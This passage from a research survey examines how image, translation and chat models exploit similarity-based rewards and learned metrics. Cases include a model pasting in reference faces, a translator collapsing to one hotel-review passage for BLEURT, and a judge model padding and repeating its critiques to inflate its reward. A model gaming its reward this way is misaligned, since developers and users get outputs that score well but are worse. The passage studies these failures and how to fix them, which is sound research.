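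The most direct evidence that this happens in training comes from *Ar2Can* (2025), which generates group pictures. A simple version of its reward cropped the area where each face was supposed to appear and compared it with the reference photograph. The model learned to exploit this reward by pasting in faces. The revised version first finds the faces in the image and matches them to the references by position, then measures likeness. A separate reward checks the pose using the prompt "Everyone is looking at the camera", so the pose no longer depends only on the user's photograph.

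Another remedy is to reward images for following the prompt as well as for likeness. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) treats these as competing goals and penalises images that do well on one and badly on the other. A pasted portrait should lose under this rule whenever the prompt calls for a different scene. The method also changes the balance between the two rewards as generation moves from coarse layout to fine detail.

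*Single Image Iterative Subject-driven Generation and Editing* (2025) adjusts a model to a single reference photograph by minimising the distance between its output and the photograph, as measured by DINO and a second encoder. These encoders were chosen because they respond more to the object than to its background. The distances still become unreliable in complex scenes, so the method trains with plain prompts such as "image of a dog". The adjusted model can then place the same dog in other settings.

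The remaining evidence on copying comes only from evaluation. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) found that models that reproduce large parts of the reference can get almost perfect identity scores. *AnyPhoto* (2026) therefore uses a second, target photograph that shows the person as the prompt describes. Its copying measure compares how close the generated face is to the supplied photograph and to the target photograph, and a higher value means more copying.

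Suppose the supplied photograph shows a woman from the front, the prompt asks for a profile, and the target is a real photograph of her in profile. The two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Scoring against the supplied photograph gives a copy of the frontal face 1 and a perfect profile 0.6. Scoring against the target reverses these scores, and therefore the preference label, even though the encoder and formula are the same.

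Such a target rarely exists for a real user's request. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) instead combines several photographs of each person into one reference embedding, which it uses only for evaluation. This reduces the influence of any single pose, expression or lighting, but only if the photographs vary, since ten passport photographs would still favour a passport pose.

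*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) rewarded facial likeness in video and raised the score on ArcFace, the face encoder used in training, from 0.578 to 0.694. The score on another face-recognition model rose by almost the same amount, from 0.581 to 0.699, so the gain was not specific to ArcFace. This check doesn't rule out copying, because a copied face could score highly on both encoders.

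## Machine translation: learned quality metrics

Most sentences have many good translations, whereas a degraded photograph has only one original. A program that compares a translation with a single human reference will therefore penalize good wording that the human translator didn't use. Developers of translation systems train metrics on human ratings so that a translation can score well even if its wording differs from the reference. They also use a system's own translations as references, so that one sentence can have a hundred of them.

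Either way, a program can rank translations without a human judge. Developers use these rankings to choose which translation the user sees at decoding, when a trained system generates output. They also use them in training to change the system itself.

### Minimum Bayes risk selection

A translation model ordinarily writes one word at a time and takes the most probable next word at each step. This is called greedy decoding. (Beam search, a common refinement, follows several probable beginnings at once.) Minimum Bayes risk selection, or MBR, instead samples many translations of the sentence, scores each against the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the best average:

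$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\in H}\;\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y'\in H}u(y,y').$$

Here $H$ is the set of sampled translations, $|H|$ is their number, and $u(y,y')$ is the metric's score for translation $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. In statistics, "risk" means expected loss. Probable translations are sampled more often, so the average estimates how well $y$ would score if the true reference were drawn from the model's own probabilities. The same kind of calculation gave 4, 3 or 0 for the five disagreeing experts, depending on the measure of error.

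Suppose a model produces three translations of a German sentence about a train. One metric counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two translations share. A stricter metric also subtracts 2 if the two translations give different times. The table gives each translation's average score against the other two.

| Translation | Shared word pairs | Stricter metric |
|---|---|---|
| A: The last train to Bern leaves at 9:15 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
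| B: The final train for Bern departs at 9:15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C: The last train to Bern departs at 9:50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A and C share four word pairs, B and C share two, and A and B share only "at 9:15". The first metric selects C because its wording overlaps most with the other two translations, even though A and B both give the time as 9:15. The stricter metric selects A.

With 128 samples, MBR needs about 16,000 comparisons per sentence. It also replaces the human reference with the model's consensus, so if most samples contain the same mistake, a translation that avoids it loses points.

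### From shared words to predicted ratings

BLEU, for decades the standard metric in translation research, counts how many of a translation's words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of matching sequences of length $n$, $c$ the length of the translation and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

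The first factor penalises translations that are shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well by including only safe words. The metric chrF compares sequences of up to six characters instead, so a word with a different ending still earns partial credit. It combines the share of the translation found in the reference, $P$, with the share of the reference found in the translation, $R$, and gives more weight to $R$:

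$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

Neither formula accounts for meaning. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) point out that replacing a word with its opposite lowers a translation's BLEU score as much as replacing the word with a synonym.

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are built from language models and trained to predict the ratings that people give to translations. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input. COMET also takes the source sentence, turns all three texts into embeddings and predicts a score from them. MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the 2025 version of MetricX, which builds on a model with 12 billion parameters and was trained on ratings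 collected between 2015 and 2023. Related metrics, called quality estimation metrics, need only the source and the translation, so a developer can use them to keep the sample with the best score.

These metrics estimate the rating a person would give a translation, rather than measuring distance in the ordinary sense. Their scores therefore reflect the raters' standards and the gaps in the set of translations the raters saw.

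### Selecting by one metric or by several

The most thorough test of selection at decoding is in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024). They sampled 128 translations of each passage from the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs, and selected one with each of 17 metrics in turn. The table shows averages over all the language pairs for some of these metrics. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the others.

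| Selected by | MetricX | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 | 21.0 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 27.1 |

On every metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best. Selecting with MetricX cut the predicted error by more than half, while chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. The drop in chrF alone is weak evidence of lower quality, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. But COMET and BLEURT, which are meant to allow for that, also fell slightly.

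To test which scores were reliable, Kovacs and colleagues had expert raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. Each error carries penalty points according to its severity, and a translation's total ranges from 0 to 25. The same rater judged all the competing translations of a passage.

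Selecting translations with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, and sometimes made the translations significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese into English. Selecting with an ensemble of several metrics improved them significantly. The best ensemble combined learned metrics with word-overlap and character-overlap metrics. It ranked the 128 samples by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank.

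Selecting translations with a single metric tended to improve fluency but reduce accuracy. In Chinese user reviews, selection by MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. With the best ensemble, the penalties were 0.34 for fluency and 1.35 for accuracy. In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX selected a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock. It predicted an error of 0.259 for this translation and 0.659 for the greedy one, but the rater took off 10 points for accuracy. COMET and one of the quality estimation metrics rated it worse than the greedy translation, and the ensemble did not select it.

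Selection can raise a metric's score much more than it raises quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 128 samples then scores about 3.7 above the average sample, of which 1.8 is real quality and the rest is error. If selection uses the average of four such metrics with independent errors, the real gain rises to 2.3 and the error falls to 0.6. Real metrics share training data and underlying models, so their errors are correlated and an ensemble helps less than this. The greedy translation is usually better than the average sample, so a selected translation can be better than average and still be no better than the greedy one.

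Earlier studies found that human raters preferred translations selected by a single learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this selection improved fluency, which modern language models achieve without help, so mainly the loss of accuracy remains. Their error counts are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with an older translation system. Only one rater judged each translation, so agreement between raters could not be measured.

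### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich used selection at decoding to find which errors COMET overlooks. They trained two ordinary translation models, one for each direction between German and English, sampled 100 translations per sentence, and compared what different metrics selected. In one example, COMET selected a translation with 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. In another, it selected a misspelling of the Algerian president's name. They noticed several such cases in which most samples had the correct number or name, as in the train example.

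They then checked the numbers across the whole test set by program and by hand. With BLEU as the selection metric, 4.4% of the numbers were genuine errors, compared with 4.6% for a relative of chrF, 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on expert error annotations instead of overall quality scores, but this more detailed human data did not prevent these errors.

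The cause was COMET's weak response to such errors. Changing a number in a correct translation lowered its score by 0.037 on average, while changing an ordinary noun in the same ways lowered it by 0.232. Scores also fell more for nouns than for numbers when Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations as references, so the poor quality of the sampled references doesn't explain the problem.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples that contained wrong numbers or names and had lower ratings. Translations selected with the retrained metric had fewer number errors, but still more than those selected with the better of the two overlap metrics. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers very similarly, and that later training can hardly change this. They tested only two early versions of COMET on one language pair,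 so the error rates may not hold for current metrics. The result is still troubling because a wrong year is an error by any standard, and COMET had generally agreed well with human ratings.

### Turning the ranking into training data

MBR is slow because the system has to write and compare many translations for every sentence. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on MBR rankings so that it could skip this step when translating. For each source sentence, they sampled between 8 and 32 translations from a language model with 7.1 billion parameters and ranked them by their average BLEURT score against one another. They then formed preference pairs from the rankings and trained the model on them with DPO. The pairs needed no human translations, because the model's own samples served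 as the references.

In one scheme, the best translation was preferred to the worst. In another, the best was preferred to the middle one, and the middle one to the worst. The two schemes worked about equally well. Pairing each translation with the next one in the ranking worked less well, probably because neighbours differ too little for the label to be informative.

Training raised one model's Chinese-to-English BLEURT score from 60.3 to 63.9 and its COMET score from 77.0 to 78.7. Before training, the model scored 63.4 and 78.3 using MBR with 32 samples, so the trained model did at least as well while generating only one translation per sentence.

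In the train example, the shared-word-pairs metric would rank C, which has the wrong time, above B, which has the right one. DPO would then make 9:50 more probable and 9:15 less probable. A developer who uses a metric to select translations at decoding can quickly replace a faulty one, but after training the preference is part of the model and affects every translation it writes.

The strength of this effect depends on $\beta$, which controls how close the policy stays to the starting model. The table shows a series of Chinese-to-English runs with the same kind of pairs.

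| $\beta$ | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

A developer who looked only at BLEURT would choose a $\beta$ of 0.3, at which both other metrics are worse than before training. Yang and colleagues observed that models trained with a small $\beta$ tended to repeat themselves. At 0.7 and above, COMET and BLEURT both improved. No human raters judged the results. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that people preferred translations selected by BLEURT, but that evidence comes from choosing among samples and does not show that training on the metric is equally safe.

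### One translation for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, show how badly training can go. They used minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss directly, without preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y).$$

For each source sentence $x$ with human translation $y$, the model with parameters $\theta$ generates 12 candidates $\hat y$. The loss $\Delta$ is lower when the metric's score is higher, so training shifts probability towards the candidates with the best scores.

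Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The model had learned to translate many different sentences as the same German passage, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced this passage for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version with one letter capitalised differently for another 386. The passage scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

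Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel passage to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews. They suspect that BLEURT's training data, drawn from similar collections, had the same bias. Training on another learned metric, BARTScore, produced a model that wrote "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Using a metric to select among samples at decoding is much less likely to cause such a collapse, because a good translation model would hardly ever generate the hotel passage. Training, however, can make a rare output common by rewarding small steps towards it.

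BLEURT caused no collapse when the model translated into English, and COMET caused none in any of the six directions, although training with COMET lowered BLEU by 15% from English into German. Yan and colleagues also made training more robust by combining metrics or by adding a loss term that rewards the exact words of the human translation. Although word overlap is a crude measure of quality, the hotel passage scores close to zero on it.

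### Evaluating systems tuned on metrics

A common precaution is to tune a system on one metric and evaluate it with another. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when the same metric, or a related one, influences both the system and its evaluation.

In one training experiment, researchers picked 80,000 translated sentences from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by the highest score on one of three quality estimation metrics, and trained a small language model on each selection. Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data. The improvement from filtering was therefore probably real,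 though the scores could not show which filter was best.

Using a metric to select translations at decoding distorted the scores more. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. From English into Chinese, selecting by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT to 74.33 and lowered COMET to 87.06. A developer comparing the two systems would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which metric they used.

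In the other three language directions, scores on both metrics improved regardless of which one was used for selection. This agreement is weak evidence of quality, because the metrics were trained on similar data and can share errors. Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting translations with a quality estimation version of MetricX improved scores on several COMET metrics, but human raters considered those translations worse than greedy ones.

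In the 2024 contest at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to select translations came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. The organisers used MetricX and a relative of COMET for the automatic ranking, but not the version of COMET that Tower-v2 used.

For 2025, the WMT organisers combined two reference-based learned metrics, a quality estimation metric, and two language models that judged translations without a reference. This broader mix didn't solve the problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair on the automatic ranking, but human raters placed it considerably lower. It was still among the best smaller open models in ten language pairs. Its developers had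 used preference tuning, but the contest could not measure how much this contributed to the gap. Some teams had trained directly on the language-model judging method that the organisers included partly to reduce bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which published the automatic results in August, warned of such bias.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction for the affected metric. Using systems that were not tuned on COMET, they train a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, then replace the tuned system's actual COMET score with the prediction. On the 2024 contest data, the standard version of the correction left overall agreement with human rankings at 0.828 and raised agreement among the strongest systems only from 0.678 to 0.685. Other choices of metrics and training systems raised the overall figure as high as 0.866,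 so the idea may be worth developing.

### Are learned metrics still better than word overlap?

Defenders of learned metrics can reply that these failures do not make BLEU a better guide, and results from the 2024 contest support them. In comparisons between Tower-v2 and other systems, COMET's agreement with human rankings was 0.83 and chrF's was 0.60, even though Tower-v2 had used COMET for selection. In Kovacs and colleagues' error annotations of Chinese-to-English translations, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.27 for COMET, 0.10 for BLEU and 0.04 for chrF. From English into Hausa, however, COMET reached 0.06 and chrF 0.08, so COMET's advantage does not extend to every language.

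In the 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues measured how well 48 automatic evaluation systems matched human ratings. chrF did better than COMET and MetricX, reversing the earlier order. In comparisons of whole translation systems, it scored 0.789, against 0.709 for COMET and 0.711 for MetricX, and it led by a smaller margin on individual passages. The test texts were harder and longer than in earlier years and covered more languages, but Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the result.

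Tuning explains part of the learned metrics' disadvantage. Leaving out the translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics raised COMET to 0.770 and MetricX to 0.756, while chrF barely changed, at 0.786, so most of COMET's disadvantage disappeared. BLEU and chrF may have held up partly because few developers now train on them, and they could lose that advantage if more did.

GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that judged without a reference, was better than any of these metrics at comparing whole systems, scoring 0.849. On individual passages it scored only 0.489, compared with 0.554 for chrF. Building preference pairs requires comparing two translations of the same passage, so a judge that ranks systems well may still label many pairs wrongly.

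Overlap metrics also depend heavily on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where human raters ranked the reference translation first with pairs where they ranked it much lower. Agreement with human ratings was about 0.15 lower in the second group for BLEU and chrF, but only 0.04 lower for COMET. Weak references are common in current tests. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues found fewer or less serious errors in Gemini's greedy translations than in the human references in all six pairs. When outputs are better than the reference, a label that rewards closeness to it can train a system to translate worse.

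## Instruction following: word overlap and meaning scores

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained three language models with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer. The results on benchmarks came close to those of training with a learned reward model, which predicts human preferences without any reference. This is surprising because requests to chat models, such as explaining inflation to a child or drafting a cover letter, have far more good answers than a sentence has good translations, which makes BLEU seem like a poor training signal.

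### How often BLEU agrees with users

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU as a source of labels. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and pick the better one. The site's dataset contains no reference answers, so the researchers had nine language models write some. For about 900 comparisons, they then checked how often the user had picked the answer with the higher BLEU score.

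| Labelling rule | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B (a very small model) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

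The paper's introduction reports 75.6% for the larger reward model. With several references, BLEU counts a word sequence if any of them contains it. Agreement rose with the number of references up to five, but the mix of models that wrote them also changed. The two-reference set came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's reference was only added fourth. A single Claude reference already gave more than 72% agreement, so using five references added at most about two percentage points over the best single reference.

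BLEU scores reflect format as well as facts. In one example, a user asked for a verdict on some financial advice, formatted as JSON. Both answers called the advice fraudulent, but the JSON answer scored 8.7 out of 100 and the plain prose answer scored 2.7. In another, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer given in two languages. The higher-scoring answer had the same language headings as the reference and the same figure of 6.1 billion. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

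BLEU also agreed with users less often when the reference differed more in length from the two answers (a correlation of −0.78 across reference models). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched words in a long text obscure the differences that matter.

### Training on BLEU

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO doesn't need preference pairs, but the model still learns from which of its own outputs came closer to the reference.

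Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They therefore used BLEU both to select the training data and to reward the answers. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, training on low-scoring prompts raised one model's benchmark average from 34.3 to 45.3, while with high-scoring prompts it fell slightly to 33.4. Selecting prompts by BLEU did not obviously disadvantage the reward model, since it did no better on prompts chosen for their low reward-model scores.

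The table gives averages over four benchmarks, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on all of them. The numbers after the model names are parameter counts in billions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
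| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU stayed within 2.4 points of the reward model on the Qwen models and did slightly better than it on Llama. On the larger Qwen model, the whole gap came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. That model did about equally well on the creative writing part of another benchmark, scoring 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model.

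When Chang and colleagues gave plain imitation of the reference answers as many training steps as GRPO, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and roughly tied with it on Llama. They note that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having good reference answers, and BLEU is only one way to learn from them.

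Two human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. The first annotator rated the BLEU version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5%, and preferred the other answer in the remaining 47.5%. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, though they did not know which version had written which answer, and they agreed only moderately. The evaluation makes a large loss of quality from using BLEU unlikely, but it is too small to establish that the two methods are equal.

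### References written by other models

Just over half of the reference answers in the main training runs came from language models and the rest from people. Chang and colleagues also tried references from one model at a time, training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts in each run.

| Source of the references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original mixture of people and models | 45.3 |
| Five references (original mixture and four models) | 44.2 |
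| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was the strongest model on this list by its Chatbot Arena rank, but its references helped the least, barely raising the trained model's score above its starting 34.3. Length may explain this, though Chang and colleagues did not test it. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens (words or word fragments), but the model in training could write at most 512. Even an answer that copied the first 512 tokens exactly would lose about a quarter of its BLEU score to the brevity penalty, since $e^{1-670/512} \approx 0.73$.

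The paper reports a correlation of 0.34 between how well a model's references agreed with users and how good the trained model became, and describes this as moderately strong. With five reference models, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance.

A reference written by a strong model already contains the right facts and a format that users like, so BLEU only has to measure how closely an answer resembles it. With references from a very small model, BLEU agreed with users less often than always choosing the longer answer did. The judgment about quality therefore comes largely from the model that wrote the reference, and users' agreement with BLEU is partly agreement with Claude or GPT-4o. Where good references exist, BLEU is fast. It scored an answer in less than a thousandth of a second, about 50 times faster than the smaller reward model. The extra references for all 50,000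 prompts cost about $350.

References from commercial models also have gaps, because some of the models declined to answer certain prompts. Chang and colleagues kept only the prompts with valid answers from all nine models, so their agreement figures exclude requests that some assistants answer and others refuse. If a developer kept a refusal as the reference, the similarity metric would reward responses that also refuse.

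An evaluation is not independent when the model that wrote the reference answers also judges the results. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) scores responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the embedding of a GPT-4o answer, and uses such scores to select preference data. The same version of GPT-4o then judges the trained models on two of the benchmarks. If GPT-4o favours its own style, that bias affects both which data is selected and how the trained models are judged.

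### Matching words by meaning

With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use this example to motivate a score that matches words by meaning. An encoder gives each token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. For a reference $x$ with tokens $x_i$ and an output $\hat x$ with tokens $\hat x_j$, the score is

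$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i,\hat x_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i,\hat x_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $|x|$ and $|\hat x|$ are the numbers of tokens. Recall $R$ measures how well the output covers the reference, and precision $P$ measures how much of the output has a counterpart in the reference. $F_1$ is high only if recall and precision are both high.

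An answer with a false detail can still score higher than one that gets the detail right. Take the reference "The ceremony took place in March". Answer A is "The ceremony took place in May", and answer B is "Organisers handed out prizes during March". Suppose A's five shared words match the reference with a cosine of 0.98 and the months match at 0.80, which gives A a recall of 0.95. Suppose B's month matches at 0.98 and the other five reference words reach 0.82 on average, which gives B a recall of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight, but the month would need more than about 4.4 times the weight of each of the other words for B to score higher here.

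Chang and colleagues tried BERTScore as a reward for chat, with the same five references per prompt as in their BLEU test. The benchmark average was 44.2 for both metrics. Combining BLEU with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, gave 41.6. These were single runs, but replacing BLEU with BERTScore made far less difference than replacing the original references with Gemini's, which lowered the score by 10.7 points.

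### Rewards from sentence embeddings

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (May 2026) tested its embedding-similarity reward on Tibetan with a four-billion-parameter model. On translation, the reward did worse than training the model to imitate the references in the same data. Imitation reached an embedding similarity of 0.83 against 0.72, and GPT-5.2 as judge preferred its translations 59.2% to 33.5%. On headlines, imitation again had more words in common with the references, but the judge preferred the headlines from the embedding reward, 51.2% to 35.1%. An article can have many good headlines, so a single reference is a poorer target for imitation than it is in translation. After the translation training, the model trained with the embedding reward also kept more of its ability in Chinese, scoring 47.0 on a reading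 test against 41.8 after imitation.

The researchers expected that text mixing Tibetan and Chinese could earn a high reward because the encoder was multilingual, so they added a script check. Without the check, the model often mixed the languages. But the only such run with a reported figure, which used a reward combining BLEU and embeddings, ended at a similarity of 0.23, far below the 0.56 measured before reinforcement learning. Mixing therefore did not earn a high embedding score, and unstable training seems a likelier cause of the mixing than a flaw in the metric. With the check, training on the embedding reward reached a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for a BLEU reward. This comparison favours the embedding reward because embedding similarity was also the test measure.

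*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* has the same weakness to a greater degree. It trains small GPT-2 models on five simple tasks, with answers from GPT-4o-mini as targets, and reports the reward but no separate measure of success. When the task was to copy a text exactly, the average reward settled between about 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect copy scores 1, so many outputs contained errors, but the reward curve doesn't show whether they were missing a comma or a whole sentence. When the task was to turn a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward levelled off at about 0.4 while the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety. The paper warns that templated answers can score well on such a reward.

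### Pairs labelled by BERTScore or by questions

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares BERTScore labels with labels based on answering questions. Its task differs from chat. One language model reads a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the text from the first model's activation, the list of numbers it computes internally at the last word. The original text is the reference. The second model wrote eight reconstructions per text, and the ones a scoring rule ranked best and worst became a preference pair for DPO.

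For the question-based rules, a language model answered a question about the original using only the reconstruction, then graded its own answer against the original. "Gist" questions are about the overall meaning, and "detail" questions are about a specific fact. In practice, all scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Preference labels | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
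| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

The question-based labels improved the recovery of gist and detail, but BERTScore fell. Length may be one reason for the drop. In the main experiments, DPO with a mixed reward made reconstructions longer and more repetitive, and BERTScore's precision drops when an output contains words without a counterpart in the reference text.

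The run with BERTScore labels is harder to interpret. Its small losses on gist and detail are probably noise, since repeated runs with another reward varied by about 0.01. Training on these labels also did not raise BERTScore itself, whereas in translation, training on labels from the learned metric BLEURT did raise BLEURT. This is good evidence that the BERTScore pairs taught the model very little, but it does not show how a model with a much higher BERTScore would perform.

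The same judge supplied the question-based labels and the test scores, which could inflate the gains. Two findings suggest that this does not explain all of the gains: labels from gist questions also improved answers to detail questions, and the judge's grades closely followed those of GPT-4.1-mini on a separate sample. However, recovery worsened on one measure, the overlap in names and numbers between reconstruction and original, which fell from 0.232 to 0.201 with gist labels and to 0.219 with detail labels.

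Zhao and colleagues also counted how often different rewards picked the same pair of reconstructions. When the reward combined question scores with a score for matching names and numbers, raising the name-and-number score's weight from 20% to 30% left 97.8% of the pairs unchanged. Rewards based on only one of the two scores picked the same pair just 14.2% of the time. The choice of what to measure therefore mattered more than small changes to the weights, although a different pair does not always mean a flipped label.

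### Rewarding coverage of a human critique

Training a model on recall has very different effects from training it on precision. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of answers by writing a critique and naming the better answer. A judge can choose correctly for bad reasons, and about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique. So they added a reward for critiques that resembled a human critique of the same two answers. Another language model listed the points in both critiques and matched them.

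The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to produce too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose, although the paper gives no figures for this run. Recall encourages this because extra points don't lower the score. If the human made two points, a judge that makes ten and happens to include both has a recall of 100%, while a judge that makes only one of the two has 50%.

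Recall had looked like the best option before training. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, recall over all points, with Gemini matching the points, gave the right verdict on 46, while $F_1$ was right on 42. The test critiques came from models that had not yet trained on recall, so they contained little of the padding that recall fails to detect.

The researchers switched to $F_1$ and compared only the core points of each critique. For $k$ matched points, $n$ points from the judge and $m$ from the human, $F_1 = 2k/(n+m)$. The judge with ten points now scores $4/12 = 0.33$, and the judge with one correct point scores $2/3 = 0.67$. The reward was all or nothing, and a judge earned it only if it chose the right answer and its $F_1$ was above 0.5. This threshold allows some padding. A judge that covers both human points can add three irrelevant ones and still pass, at $4/7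 = 0.57$, but fails with four.

The final system uses $F_1$ and a model that predicts the score where no human critique exists. It raised a small judge's benchmark average from 61.6% to 64.8%. In longer training, though, the judge learned to raise its score in another way, by repeating the same critique. If the matching model counts every repetition, a judge with one correct point and three wrong ones can raise its precision from 25% to 67% by stating the correct point six times. The judge's responses became very long and its choices got worse, while its critique reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues then instructed the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

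### Length, phrasing, coverage and accuracy

The recall run shows that coverage followed the metric most directly in these experiments. Formatting also changed consistently in Chang and colleagues' chat models, as the table shows for their answers to the four benchmarks. Markdown is the set of symbols that chat programs turn into headings, lists and bold type. Imitation here means one pass over the references.

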